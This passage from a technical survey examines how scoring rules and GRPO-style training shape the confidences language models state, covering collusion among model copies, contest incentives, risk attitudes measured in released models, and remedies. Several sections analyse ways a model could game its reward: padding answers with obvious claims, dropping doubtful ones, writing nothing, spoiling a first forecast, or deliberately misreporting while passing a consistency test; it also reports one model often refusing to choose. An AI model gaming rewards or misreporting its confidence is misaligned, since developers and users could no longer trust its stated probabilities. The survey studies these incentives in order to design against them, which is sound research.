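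With two forecasters, the payer can prevent this by paying each one their own score minus the other's, so the total is always zero and they can't gain by colluding. Larger groups are harder, because some members can collude at the expense of the rest. Freeman and colleagues found a solution for reports that stay away from 0% and 100%, but they estimate it could require payments of about 10 trillion units with five forecasters and reports between 10% and 90%. Scaling the payments down would leave many forecasters with almost no reason to be accurate.

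Neyman and Roughgarden removed the restriction. In a group of m forecasters, each receives

own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average report + α × probability that this average gave to what happened.

The first two terms make a coalition's total payment depend only on its average report. With a suitable constant α, the last term ensures that changing this average lowers the total in at least one outcome. Each forecaster still does best by reporting honestly, because the added terms don't depend on their own report.

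The coalition may still find a change that every member expects to raise the coalition's total payment. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposes preventing this too by pairing forecasters at random and paying each the difference between the two scores. But the proof covers only collusion between the two members of a pair. Suppose the forecasters at 40% and 80% are in a group of four and both report 60%. They have a two-thirds chance of being paired with outsiders, in which case they gain 0.08 together, and they lose nothing together if they are paired with each other.

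Copies of one model would face this incentive only if the developer rewarded each copy for the group's total score, the copies had different evidence, and they could communicate before reporting. If they can't communicate, each copy's report affects only its own part of the total, so honesty is still best. If they can, they should usually share evidence instead of averaging. Two copies that start at 50% and each find independent evidence that moves them to 80% should both report 94% after sharing it. Those reports are honest, but because they agree, a developer can no longer use disagreement between copies as a sign of uncertainty.

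### Contests with one winner

A prize for the best score can distort reports even if nobody colludes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and another who believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, a 20% chance by their own estimate. If the first forecaster reports 91% instead, they win whenever the event happens, an 80% chance by their own estimate, and their expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.012.

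Real contestants do this kind of calculation. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled what his rivals would submit and then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Contests over many events do not necessarily fix the problem. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster may have reason to hedge. Suppose a forecaster knows which outcome has a 60% chance in each of 90 independent events, while a rival reports 50% every time. Honest reports of 60% win the contest if the likelier outcome occurs at least 50 times, which has an 83% chance. Reports of 55% win if it occurs at least 48 times, which has a 92% chance. Hedging lowers the forecaster's average score but makes winning more likely.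 Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters will be nearly honest if both have a chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's reports.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't always be strictly best unless the contest includes some randomness. Their remedy is a lottery in which each of n forecasters wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

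where all scores lie between 0 and 1. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now expects to win 50.5% of the time by being honest and 49.9% by reporting 91%. The drawback is that with a single event nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so the most accurate forecaster often loses. With many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

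A simpler lottery would set each person's chance of winning to their score divided by the sum of all the scores. Witkowski and colleagues show that honest reporting is then no longer each person's best strategy, because the sum depends on whether the event happens. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, causes the same problem because the standard deviation also depends on whether the event happens.

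### GRPO with two samples

With only two outputs per prompt, normalized GRPO is a winner-take-all contest. Suppose the outputs earn rewards a and b, with a larger. Their average is (a + b)/2 and their standard deviation is (a − b)/2, so the normalized advantages are +1 and −1 no matter how close the rewards are.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two outputs forecast 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows the advantage of the honest 0.8 forecast under the Brier score. The advantage of the 0.9 forecast is the same size with the opposite sign.

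| | If the event happens | If it does not | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalization | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 |
| With normalization | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |

Without normalization, each output's advantage is half the difference between the two scores. Apart from scale, this is the same payment that prevents two forecasters from colluding, and it favours honesty. With normalization, the higher forecast wins whenever the event happens, under any proper scoring rule. Training therefore pushes forecasts to the limit, as it does in large groups.

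The contest would do less harm if each output contained forecasts of many events and received one total score. Suppose each of 90 independent events has a 60% chance. An output whose forecasts are all slightly above 60% beats one whose forecasts are all slightly below it only if more than about 54 of the events happen, and the chance of that is roughly even. There is then little pressure to move all the forecasts up or down together. The best forecaster's motive to hedge also largely disappears, because both outputs come from the same model and neither is reliably ahead.

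### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

So far, each output's reward has depended only on that output and what happened. Some developers also reward outputs for differing from the others in their group, so that the model does not give the same answer every time. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group's average reward changes what the model learns when rewards depend on the group in this way.

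For a group of K outputs, they show that the expected update pushes the model towards outputs with a high value of

own expected reward + α × total expected reward of the other outputs.

To maximise the group's average reward, α should be 1. Under GRPO without normalization, it is −1/(K − 1), because an output that raises the others' rewards also raises the average that GRPO subtracts from its own reward. Training therefore favours outputs that beat the rest of their group, even if they do so by lowering the others' rewards.

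An ordinary Brier or logarithmic score avoids this problem because one output's report doesn't affect another's score. The second term is then the same for every output and favours none of them. The scores in a group may still rise and fall together because they can depend on the same event, but no output can influence that event.

A bonus for being different has no effect in a group of two, because both outputs receive the same bonus and it cancels when GRPO compares their rewards. GRPO gives the bonus a third of its proper weight in a group of four and three sevenths in a group of eight.

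This matters for uncertainty because a model can express a probability through how often it gives each answer. If 70% of a country's adults would answer "yes" to a survey question, a model that imitates a random adult should say "yes" 70% of the time. Gao and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to do this. They rewarded each answer with twice its share in the survey, minus the fraction of the other outputs that gave the same answer. If the survey share of answer y is t(y) and the model gives that answer with frequency π(y), the average reward is

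2Σ t(y)π(y) − Σ π(y)² = Σ t(y)² − Σ [π(y) − t(y)]².

This is highest when the model's frequencies π match the survey's. It is also the expected quadratic score of someone who reports π as a forecast of a random adult's answer.

The next table shows how often each method should lead the model to say "yes" in the 70% example, calculated from the formulas. The last column gives the squared error that Gao and colleagues measured on 510 new questions. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

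| Method | Outputs per group | "Yes" in the example | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 100% | 0.491 |
| GRPO | 4 | 100% | 0.181 |
| GRPO | 8 | 97% | 0.179 |
| No group average subtracted | 2 | 90% | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 70% | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 70% | 0.077 |

With two outputs per group, GRPO made the model give the most popular answer almost every time, so its answers matched public opinion less well than before training. Adding standard-deviation normalization gave a similar error, 0.508. Team-GRPO, the proposed correction, rewards each output for how much it adds to the group's total.

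A similar problem appeared with open-ended requests, where the reward combined an output's quality with its difference from the other outputs in its group. With two outputs per group, GRPO training reduced the number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. Giving difference more weight made GRPO's answers less varied, as the theory predicts for this reward.

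These experiments did not involve stated confidence, but the theorem would apply to some confidence rewards. Suppose a developer rewards each output for stating a confidence close to the share of the other outputs that are right. If the model is overconfident, a wrong answer lowers the other outputs' scores, which helps that output in the comparison. With eight outputs, 90% confidence and 50% accuracy, this would favour wrong answers by about 0.11. A bonus of 1 for correctness would easily outweigh that, but without a bonus, training would push the model towards wrong answers.

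### Several answers with probabilities

A single output can also contain several reports. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers to each question, with a confidence for each answer. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier penalties.

A risk-averse person might hedge between the three confidences, which is why experimenters often pay for one task chosen at random. A learner that maximises average reward has no reason to hedge, because each confidence affects only its own penalty. It also has no reason to fail deliberately, because each correct answer adds 1 to the reward, while its Brier penalty has a weight of only one third. The bonus for a correct answer is therefore three times the minimum needed to discourage deliberate failure.

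The table compares this method with single-answer RLCR. For the new method, it shows the accuracy and calibration error of the first answer listed.

| Questions | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, three answers | Calibration error, one answer | Calibration error, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with passages removed | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
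| Programming | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

On HotpotQA, the model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 100%. But each question had only one correct answer, and the model's three answers included it less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been far lower. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a habit the model had before reinforcement learning, which the training did not overcome. The reward favoured honest confidences, but training can't reinforce outputs that the model rarely or never produces.

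Another likely explanation for the lower accuracy on medical diagnosis is that the model had no incentive to put the best diagnosis first. Several diagnoses could be correct for the same patient, and the reward did not depend on their order. The three-answer model still averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by the single-answer model.

Rewarding each correct answer also gives a model a reason to present one answer as several. Puri and colleagues required the answers to be different, but this is hard to enforce for computer programs. In one example, the model wrote three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third both turn the numbers into text and compare the lengths, and differ only in how they arrange the steps.

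### Many claims in one text

This problem is worse in a long text because the model chooses which claims to make and how many. For any fixed set of claims, reporting every confidence honestly maximizes a sum or average of proper scores. But changing the set can raise the reward further.

Suppose a model has written two claims, one with a 90% chance of being right and one with a 60% chance. It could drop the 60% claim or add an obvious one with a 99% chance. The table shows the expected results if the model reports its confidence in every claim honestly. The RLCR reward for a claim is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if not, minus the Brier penalty.

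| Text | Total RLCR reward | Average RLCR reward | Total Brier penalty | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 1.17 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Doubtful claim dropped | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Obvious claim added | 2.15 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

If the developer adds up the RLCR rewards for all the claims, the model does best by adding as many claims as possible. If the developer averages them instead, the model can raise its reward by dropping the doubtful claim, even though a reader might find it useful. If the model keeps the doubtful claim, it can still raise the average by adding the obvious one. If the developer only adds up Brier penalties, the model can avoid any penalty by writing nothing.

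The developer could subtract a fixed amount for each claim. Under RLCR, if that amount is 0.25, a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. But the obvious claim would still add 0.73, so the deduction would discourage doubtful claims without preventing padding.

A better approach is to prevent the confidence reward from influencing which claims the model makes. The developer could write the text first and train only the confidences, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did with single answers. Alternatively, a grader could use a fixed list of points for each question and score the model's probability for every point, including those it would otherwise omit. This second method works only if someone can write the list in advance.

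### Forecasts of one event over time

A model may also forecast the same event several times as news arrives. Ye and colleagues had their news-searching model forecast each event on several dates before it was settled, and gave each forecast its own Brier score. A learner that maximises average reward again does best by reporting honestly on every date. A risk-averse person would have reason to hedge, because a bold early forecast gives them a stake in how the event turns out.

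Training on several dates gave better forecasts than training on one. The strongest version reduced the average Brier penalty from 0.731 to 0.626 on the main test, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, another set of questions. Ye and colleagues also had one model judge evidence that another had gathered, and found that training had improved both the search for evidence and the probabilities based on it.

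The 1,028 training events provided 3,965 forecasting tasks, but the forecasts for each event were all scored against the same outcome. A surprising outcome therefore counted against several forecasts at once, and the data contained less information about calibration than 3,965 separate events would have.

In one version, the model kept a notebook from one date to the next. Training rewarded each forecast separately and gave early notes no credit for improving later forecasts. This gave the model less reason to write useful notes, but still no reason to misreport its beliefs.

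A reward for improvement could give the model a reason to misreport its first forecast. Suppose the developer rewarded only the rise in score from the first forecast to the second. If training credited the first forecast with that later reward, the model would do best by making the first forecast as bad as possible. Adding a reward for the first score wouldn't restore honesty, because the first score would then cancel out of the total and the model could report anything on the first date without changing its reward.

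## Risk attitudes and stated beliefs of released models

A plain policy gradient is risk neutral, but the model it trains may not be. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model reasons about how its answer will be scored, it could choose a safe number for the same reasons as the participants in Ouagadougou. A proper reward would discourage this only weakly, because small misreports reduce the expected reward very little, and after release no reward corrects it.

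### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated beliefs with their medical decisions. The researchers described a patient to a model and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Separating the conversations stops the stated probability from influencing the decision, which is hard to arrange with people. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. For each condition, they used 200 cases with known outcomes and repeated every question five times.

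Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses some of them and not others. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often, the model had information that the 30% didn't reflect. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information relevant to the decision, then among patients given the same probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that this holds however the model weighs right and wrong diagnoses. It also holds if the model is risk averse or distorts probabilities when choosing, so neither can explain why a model fails this test.

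All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the test. To measure by how much, the researchers trained a program to predict the outcome from the stated probability, then gave it the model's decision as well. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a small open model, but by only 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. Some individual reductions were larger, such as 22% for DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease, but only 8 of the 16 were clearly above zero.

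A model can fail without concealing anything. When the researchers repeated a question, the stated probability typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If each report is a noisy reading of a steadier internal estimate, the decision will carry information that the report lacks, even when the model reports as well as it can. Miscalibration is a less likely cause, because all 16 combinations still failed after the researchers adjusted the reports to match observed frequencies.

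A pass would not rule out hedging either. A risk-averse model would pass because it would still give a different report for each belief, so its reports would contain the same information as its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

They also checked whether decisions shifted towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rose. A model that hedged would also pass this check. Nine cases clearly showed the pattern, six were weakly consistent with it, and only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated it.

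The models did worse on a check that involved no decisions. A patient's overall chance of diabetes should equal the average of the chances for each age group, weighted by how likely the patient is to be in each group. The models' answers typically deviated from this rule much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models whose decisions matched their stated beliefs were not reliably better at following the rule.

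### Telling a model about the scoring rule

In laboratory experiments, explaining the binarized rule's payments made people's reports less truthful. Yamin and colleagues tried something similar by stating in the prompt that squared error would determine the model's score. The table shows, in percentage points, how much reports varied under the ordinary prompt and how much they differed between the two prompts.

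| Model | Standard deviation of repeated reports | Typical difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 |

Chance alone would make two independent reports differ by about 1.4 times the standard deviation, or 13 to 16 points here, so there is no sign that the statement affected GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. It did affect Llama, most clearly on diabetes, where repeated reports varied by only 4 points but reports under the two prompts differed by 25.

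These figures measure the size of the change, not its direction, so Llama may have hedged towards 50% or become more extreme. A rule that rewards exaggeration, such as absolute error, would be a better test of whether models respond to incentives. The researchers wrote a prompt announcing that rule but reported no results for it.

The model also had nothing to gain or lose, which is normal in economic experiments on language models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published studies. Four described a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six described none, and two described one for only some tasks. A model's indifference to an imaginary payment is weak evidence about how it would respond to a reward it believed was real.

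### How models choose between gambles

Most research on models' attitudes to risk uses lotteries instead of stated probabilities. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens of an imaginary currency and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches away from the gamble is its certainty equivalent. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, but a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 because the offers rise in whole tokens. A risk-averse model scores lower.

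OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily towards risk neutrality, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They also became less sensitive to wording and to the order of the options. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both changes happened because newer models calculate the expected value and act on it. As evidence, they found that early models were closer to risk neutral when the format made the calculation easier, for example when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. Most older models could do the arithmetic too, but they more often went against the result because of details in the story.

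Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is an exception. It was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, including one about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review. It was also the least stable of the four frontier models in the stability test, where its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for the others. The paper's text calls it the most stable, but a larger spread means less stability. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. In the scenario about human review, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the sure option came first.

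Five of the nine models in the main comparison were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.50 in both cases.

In one version, which comes somewhat closer to training, the prompt said that the final number of tokens would determine either how much computing power the model received or how strongly its later responses would be steered towards helpful behaviour. Another version attached money to a person's tokens. Across these versions, 18 of the 20 statistically reliable changes were towards caution. None of the versions changed GPT-5.6 Sol's choices. If other models responded to a training reward as strongly as they did to these imagined consequences, they might hedge more than their choices over plain tokens suggest.

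### Larger stakes and what they would imply for reports

Mikaelson and colleagues also used dollar gambles that paid either 50% more or 50% less than their average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10 but valued the largest gamble at about 8% below its average. This discount rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. Like the people in Ouagadougou, the four frontier models became more cautious as payments grew. The models may be imitating human choices described in their training data, or later training may have made them careful when the stakes are high.

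The table converts these discounts into the reports that the same risk attitude would produce under a quadratic rule. It matches each discount to a utility function, then gives the best report under that function for a belief of 0.75.

| Utility function | Discount on the gamble | Best report | Models with a similar discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0% | 0.75 | Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Maverick |
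| √x | 7% | 0.69 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ln x | 13% | 0.66 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 |
| −1/x | 25% | 0.62 | Claude Sonnet 5 |

Hedging of this size would be easy to see in a calibration test. But the conversion assumes that a model would treat a score between 0 and 1 as it treats millions of dollars, which nobody has shown. At stakes of $10, the same method predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol would report honestly. A model that calculates expected values should also find that honest reports have the highest expected score under a proper rule, though the same skill would help it find the best-scoring exaggeration under an improper one.

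### Where the measurements disagree

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all 12 models they tested. They asked for a choice between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and allowed only a single-token answer (here, one letter). For open models, they read the strength of the preference directly from the scores that the model assigned to "A" and "B". They then fitted the utility function

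V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Suppose a portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 10%. To accept a standard deviation of 20% instead, Qwen3-8B would need an average return of about 11%, and Ministral 3 would need nearly 15%.

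The contrast with the near-neutral results for tokens probably has several causes. The 12 models were mostly older or smaller, and they had no room to calculate before answering. The subject may also matter, since Mikaelson and colleagues found strong risk aversion in GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only one realistic scenario, an investment decision for a pension fund. Both studies found Qwen3-8B to be among the least risk-averse models.

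Buchanan and Foster also found that irrelevant details affected the strength of a preference. Most models favoured one position when both portfolios were identical, and adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the odds between the original two. Rankings were much more stable. Models almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they seldom preferred A to B and B to C but C to A.

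Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning makes a model's attitude to risk more coherent. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted many utility functions to the choices of six small open models. The best fit predicted 94% of the choices of an instruction-tuned Llama model, but only 60% for a reasoning model of the same size. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 newer models and found that more capable ones were more consistent on all eight measures, though the evidence for one was weaker. More reasoning also strengthened the link between a model's survey answers and its advice. The reasoning model in the earlier study was small and dates from early 2025, so the newer evidence is a better guide to current systems.

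Fish and colleagues give the strongest reason not to infer much from lottery choices. For the 29 models that were competent and consistent enough to score, they compared answers to survey questions about activities such as skydiving, choices between lotteries, and advice on real people's dilemmas, such as whether to change careers. Models with more adventurous survey answers gave riskier advice, but lottery choices did not predict the advice. Claude Opus 5, for example, said it was fairly likely to go whitewater rafting, but recommended a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, a gamble worth $100,000 on average.

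When prizes were only $10, many models treated the lotteries as mathematics problems and chose the higher expected value. Differences between models appeared only when prizes reached about $1,000. A test with small prizes could therefore make a model look risk neutral when it would be cautious elsewhere.

If lottery choices do not predict how risky a model's advice is, they are a poor basis for predicting how it will state probabilities during training. Training can also change a model's risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new choices. A risk attitude measured in a released model reflects its training so far, and further training with a scoring rule could alter or override it.

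### Are AI forecasts too cautious or too extreme?

Forecasting contests avoid some of these problems because they score models on real events. But the main results published in 2026 measure accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises caution and exaggeration alike and so does not show the direction of an error. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of 11 analyses, reports average Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Being 14 points too cautious on every question, or 14 points too extreme, could produce the gap of 0.02, but so could less knowledge of the subjects being forecast.

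Newer models have closed most or all of that gap, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). This is good evidence that their forecasts are useful, but a model could match the superforecasters' average score and still be overconfident on some kinds of question and too cautious on others.

Contest entries also reflect their builders' decisions. In the spring 2026 contest run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, 173 AI systems forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning builders average several forecasts, adjust the results for calibration and set upper and lower limits on the final probability. The limits suggest that builders worry about extreme errors, but they are only weak evidence that the models' own forecasts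 are too extreme.

Some systems also see a market's estimate before they answer. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, so most would have done better by copying it. A forecast close to that price is weak evidence of what the model would have believed without it. To find out whether models are too cautious or too extreme, organisers would need to collect forecasts made without a market price, before the builder adjusts them, and compare each stated probability with how often the events given that probability happened.

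## Carrying the laboratory remedies over to training

Economists binarize payments because they can't observe how much a person dislikes risk. A developer can binarize a reward in a line or two of code, by giving 1 if a random number between 0 and 1 is above the Brier penalty and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the same as under the ordinary quadratic rule. A plain policy gradient already maximises the average, so binarizing leaves the best report unchanged and only adds noise.

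Binarizing the reward, with a separate draw for each report, adds a lot of noise. If a class of answers is right 75% of the time, it takes about 1,200 answers to show that a report of 75% earns more on average than a report of 70% under the Brier score. With the binarized reward, it takes about 148,000, which is more than half the answers Qwen2.5-3B wrote in one of Tan and colleagues' training runs.

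### When training applies a curve to the reward

Binarizing the reward is useful if the algorithm does not maximise the average reward. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, any increasing function of it still ranks 1 above 0, so the best report is the one most likely to earn a 1. The table shows the best stated confidence for a model that is right 75% of the time, when each sampled output has its own answer.

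| Training objective | Brier score | Binarized Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = −2 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Worst half of rewards | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Exponential, β = −2, with a bonus of 1 for a right answer | 0.39 | 0.29 |

In the last row, binarizing makes the bias worse, as it can for people who have a stake in the event. The developer can avoid this by binarizing the whole reward, including the bonus, so that the chance of winning is (1 + RLCR reward)/2, the same chance that matching probabilities offers. The best confidence to report is then 0.75 again, and the model still gains by trying to answer correctly.

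Another remedy needs no random draws. An experimenter has to estimate a person's utility function, but a developer who sets β knows that function exactly and can use the rule that Liu and Saona derived for it. With β = −2, an honest report of 0.75 would earn 0.83 for a right answer and 0.24 for a wrong one, instead of 0.94 and 0.44. Both remedies have only been derived so far, and a developer can avoid the problem they solve by maximising average reward.

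### Why binarizing does not repair normalization

When all the outputs in a group forecast one event, normalization divides their rewards by one number if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Binarizing changes the two numbers but does not make them equal. Bereket and Leskovec derived a formula for the normalized advantage that shows what happens to the reports, although they did not apply it to this reward.

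Suppose that the event has a true probability of 0.8, the group is large, all its reports are close to r, and each output gets its own random draw. An output wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. The standard deviations of the rewards in the two cases are

σ₁ = (1 − r)√[r(2 − r)] and σ₀ = r√(1 − r²).

At the honest report of 0.8, these are 0.20 and 0.48, so normalization gives too much weight to the case where the event happens. A slightly higher report raises the chance of winning at a rate of 2(1 − r) in that case and lowers it at a rate of 2r in the other. After normalization, the two effects balance when

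0.8 × 2(1 − r)/σ₁ = 0.2 × 2r/σ₀.

Substituting the standard deviations and squaring both sides gives 15r² + 2r − 16 = 0, so r ≈ 0.97. Training raises reports below this value and lowers reports above it, so they settle there.

This is still far from 0.8, though less extreme than under the ordinary Brier score, where normalization pushes reports to the limit. Smaller groups bring the reports closer to 0.8. They settle near 0.84 with eight outputs and at 0.8 with two. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 when one output wins and the other loses, and zero otherwise, so an output's average advantage equals its chance of winning minus the other's.

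Using one random draw for the whole group would remove the bias at any group size. Suppose two outputs report 0.8, which is the honest report, and 0.9. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.04 and 0.01. The draw falls between those numbers 3% of the time, and then only the report of 0.9 wins. If the event does not happen, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.81, and the report of 0.8 wins alone 17% of the time. Since the event has an 80% chance of happening, the honest report wins alone in 3.4% of groups and the higher one in 2.4%. In larger groups, the draw splits the reports at a cutoff. Reports above it win if the event happens and reports below it win if it does not, so for any one cutoff the standard deviation is the same in both cases.

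The drawback is that the model learns nothing from about 94% of groups in the example, because both outputs win or both lose. Removing normalization is simpler, wastes no information and has worked in several experiments. A shared draw would matter more for someone who uses a risk-averse objective on forecasts of one event. With β = −2 and a true probability of 0.75, separate draws would move the best report from 0.75 to 0.95, while a shared draw would leave it at 0.75.

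### Separate signals for the answer and the confidence

Experimenters stop people from hedging between two tasks by paying for one of them at random. In training, a coin toss could decide whether an output's reward is its score for correctness or its Brier score. On average, this reward is half the RLCR reward, so a risk-neutral learner has the same incentives as under RLCR, but the reward is noisier.

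Training allows a stricter separation, because the algorithm can credit each reward to particular words. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the words before the marker, and the reward for confidence changes only those after it. The model is therefore not rewarded for the words that produce a deliberately wrong answer, however accurate its stated confidence is.

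Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with eight outputs per group. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, no confidence requested | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, confidence requested | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate signals | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Same two rewards without separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

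In the first row, confidence is measured by the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Separate signals preserved accuracy and gave the best calibration. On three programming tests, they gave 51.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.175, compared with 51.4% and 0.287 for correctness-only training and 48.2% and 0.186 for RLCR.

Much of RLCR's accuracy gap comes from having to state a confidence, though Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to a conflict between RLCR's two goals. The correctness-only model lost three points when it also had to state a confidence, which left RLCR only 0.9 points behind. Comparing the last two rows gives better evidence for separation, because the confidence reward was the same in both.

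They also prove that accuracy and calibration conflict for an overconfident model whose more confident answers are more often right. Making those answers more likely raises accuracy, but it also raises average confidence, which is already too high. They treat the model's accuracy as fixed when they derive how to improve calibration. Their result concerns the direction of a single training step, so it doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem about the best policy under RLCR.

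Tan and colleagues point out that the confidence reward in this experiment was not a proper scoring rule. It penalised the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which combined the output's own result (1 or 0) with the share of its group that was right. If the two parts have equal weight, 75% of answers are right and the model can't tell which, the target is 0.875 for right answers and 0.375 for wrong ones. The model then does best by reporting 0.875 rather than an honest 0.75. If the target were only the group's share, reporting 0.75 would be best in a large group.

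Using only the group's share nevertheless raised the calibration error to 0.209, perhaps because it doesn't reward the model for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on the same question. Using only the output's own result gave an error of 0.138 but lowered accuracy to 58.7%. An obvious next experiment is to keep the separation and use the Brier score for the confidence. Damani and colleagues did something close to this when they trained only the analysis and confidence, and accuracy held at 62.0%.

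Rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately has limits, because the same parameters produce both. Training on the reward for one can still change the other.

The extra question that Tsakas proposed for detecting a hidden stake has little use in training, because the developer knows every reward the model receives. It might be useful for a released model that seems to favour one outcome, but the experimenter would first have to find a prize that the model values.

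### Correction curves and known probabilities

A developer could fit a correction curve for a model by asking it about dice or urns and putting the numbers in the prompt. Known probabilities also greatly reduce the data needed to measure distortion. Detecting a five-point error at 75% from outcomes alone takes about 300 events. If the probability is known and repeated reports vary by about 10 points, as they did in the medical study by Yamin and colleagues, 16 reports are enough.

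*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind built from three simulated worlds. In one, a model reads a short memo about a company and estimates the chance that it will default on its debts. The memo leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome, so one company can default while another with an identical memo does not. The researchers can calculate the exact probability of default, which was 12.3% for one healthcare company. The other two worlds concern decisions on academic papers and an AI agent that may be leaking a secret through file names.

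Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 examples with known outcomes for each case and measured how much each model lost in expectation under the logarithmic rule by not reporting the true probability. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest loss on academic papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two. Knowing the exact probabilities also let them find a flaw in a standard check of calibration within subgroups. When they estimated the error from a finite set of outcomes, even the true probabilities appeared miscalibrated.

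This benchmark can't provide a correction curve by itself. The models have to infer from examples how the memos relate to outcomes, so a report of 30% for a 12% risk may be an honest mistake. The simple dice events in Ouagadougou made such mistakes less likely, and a test for models should be equally easy.

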